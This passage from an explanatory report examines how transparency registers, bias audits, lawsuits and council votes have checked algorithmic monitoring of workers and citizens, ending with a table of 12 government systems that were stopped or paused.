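The campaign group Worker Info Exchange is now using such evidence to seek compensation. It has filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, arguing that Uber's pay system broke privacy law and reduced their earnings (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). It claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The court has not yet ruled.

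Companies could provide much of this information without a lawsuit. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) calls on them to publish a register of the algorithms they use to manage workers and to give specific reasons for each decision. A driver locked out after a failed face check, for example, would learn how closely the photograph matched, the score needed to pass and the driver's usual score. A dismissed courier would learn how many customers had complained and what share of other workers had the same risk score.

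Privacy International also wants companies to let workers' representatives and public interest groups test the software. A ride-hailing firm could give a union a working copy to simulate passengers' requests and see which drivers receive them. The union could then change one characteristic at a time, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. Under the proposal, companies worried that open testing would help people cheat could limit access to approved organisations.

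### Public registers with missing entries

Governments can publish similar information about their own systems. The Netherlands launched a national algorithm register in December 2022, but government bodies did not have to list their systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

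A British government advisory body had called for a mandatory transparency duty, as it noted in *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021). The government began with a voluntary standard and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the standard's register had only 33 entries, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The duty does not cover police forces or local councils, so the Metropolitan Police does not have to register its facial recognition cameras.

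Few ordinary people are likely to read such a register. In research BritainThinks did for the British government, participants knew almost nothing about public bodies' use of algorithms and thought they would be unlikely to use information about it in daily life (*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, 2021). A register can still help journalists, lawyers and campaigners, who need to know that a system exists before they can ask for its error rates. But it helps them little if agencies leave out their most controversial systems.

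### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit before using certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

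The law covers only software that plays a decisive part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. An outsider cannot tell whether the others broke the law, decided that it did not cover them, or used no such software.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department had received only two complaints and, after examining 32 companies, had found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline about hiring software, staff failed to direct 75% of the calls properly.

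Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so a system that relies on complaints was likely to struggle. The comptroller reviewed the same companies as the city and found problems the city had missed, which is a good argument for auditing the regulator as well as the companies.

### Votes on police surveillance

More than 20 American cities and counties have passed laws that require police to get approval from elected representatives before they buy or use surveillance technology. The police usually have to publish a proposed policy and report each year on how they used the equipment. The approval requirement gives outsiders some control before a department has spent money on a system and come to depend on it.

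City councils can approve a surveillance system over strong objections. San Diego's police began using cameras in streetlights in 2018, mostly without residents' knowledge, and the mayor cut off their access in 2020 after protests. The city then passed an oversight law and set up a privacy board. In 2023 the board recommended rejecting a new network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, but the council approved it.

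A mayor can also bypass a council vote. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's contract with Flock, the number-plate camera company. In October the mayor announced a five-month extension at no cost, which did not need the council's approval. Voters can also weaken surveillance oversight laws. In 2024 San Franciscans passed a measure that lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval.

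Counting only rejected purchases would understate the effect of these laws, because police may drop plans they expect to be voted down or accept stricter rules to win approval. Measuring the full effect would require comparing similar cities with and without such laws.

### How monitoring systems came to a stop

The table covers 12 systems that governments ended, paused or substantially changed. One is a British tool that rated visa applicants partly by nationality. The Home Office dropped it in 2020, shortly before a court hearing. Another is the software that sorted unemployed people in Poland, where the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that the rules for such profiling had to be set out in law.

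| System | What triggered the stop | Years in use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City's own pilot | Under 1 | Caseworkers chose whom to investigate |
| Essex facial recognition | Study commissioned by police | Under 2 | Police planned to resume |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Lawsuit and federal scrutiny | 2 | Staff reviewed the software's findings |
| San Diego's police access to streetlight cameras | Mayor, after protests | 2 | New cameras approved in 2023 |
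| Rotterdam's fraud model | City, after auditors' criticism | 4 | Work on a successor paused |
| Australia's Robodebt | Court challenge | 4 | Officials needed more evidence of a debt |
| Dutch SyRI | Court ruling | About 5 | Other data-matching programmes |
| Polish profiling of the unemployed | Court ruling | 5 | No replacement |
| British visa tool | Lawsuit | 5 | Interim process without nationality scoring |
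| Chicago's risk scores | Police decision, after outside criticism | 6 | No replacement announced |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | Police decision, citing costs, after a local campaign | 8 | Another data-based approach to patrols |
| Sweden's sick-child benefit model | Regulator's inspection, after journalists' investigation | At least 8 | Absence data from employers |

Half of these systems ran for five years or more. The two shortest-lived were in Amsterdam and Essex, where the organisations had paid for tests of their own systems and acted on the results. Courts had more power to stop a system, but they acted only after somebody had found out enough to sue.

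Several triggers often combined to stop a system, so crediting only one type of institution in each case would be misleading. In Sweden, journalists, a supervisory body and the data protection regulator all contributed. In Los Angeles, the police blamed the budget, but campaigners had opposed the software for years.

Ending a system did not usually end the monitoring. In several cases officials kept the same aim but changed the method, which could be an improvement. In Michigan, for example, staff could reject a false accusation that the software would have upheld. The Dutch government, by contrast, continued to match data on residents of poor neighbourhoods after the SyRI ruling.

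*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines a larger set of 61 systems that governments in several countries had cancelled or paused. The most common reason for stopping a system was the agency's own doubt about whether it worked. This suggests that evidence of poor performance can persuade officials who are unmoved by objections to surveillance.

Both sets of cases overrepresent successes, because a cancelled system often leaves a court judgment, an audit or a news story, while one that nobody challenges may leave no public record. Some systems have survived well-organised challenges. France's benefits agency still scores claimants despite a case brought in 2024, and London's police won in the High Court. The checks would look strong if these 12 systems came from a total of 50, but very weak if they came from 5,000. No public register is complete enough to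 show which total is closer to the truth.
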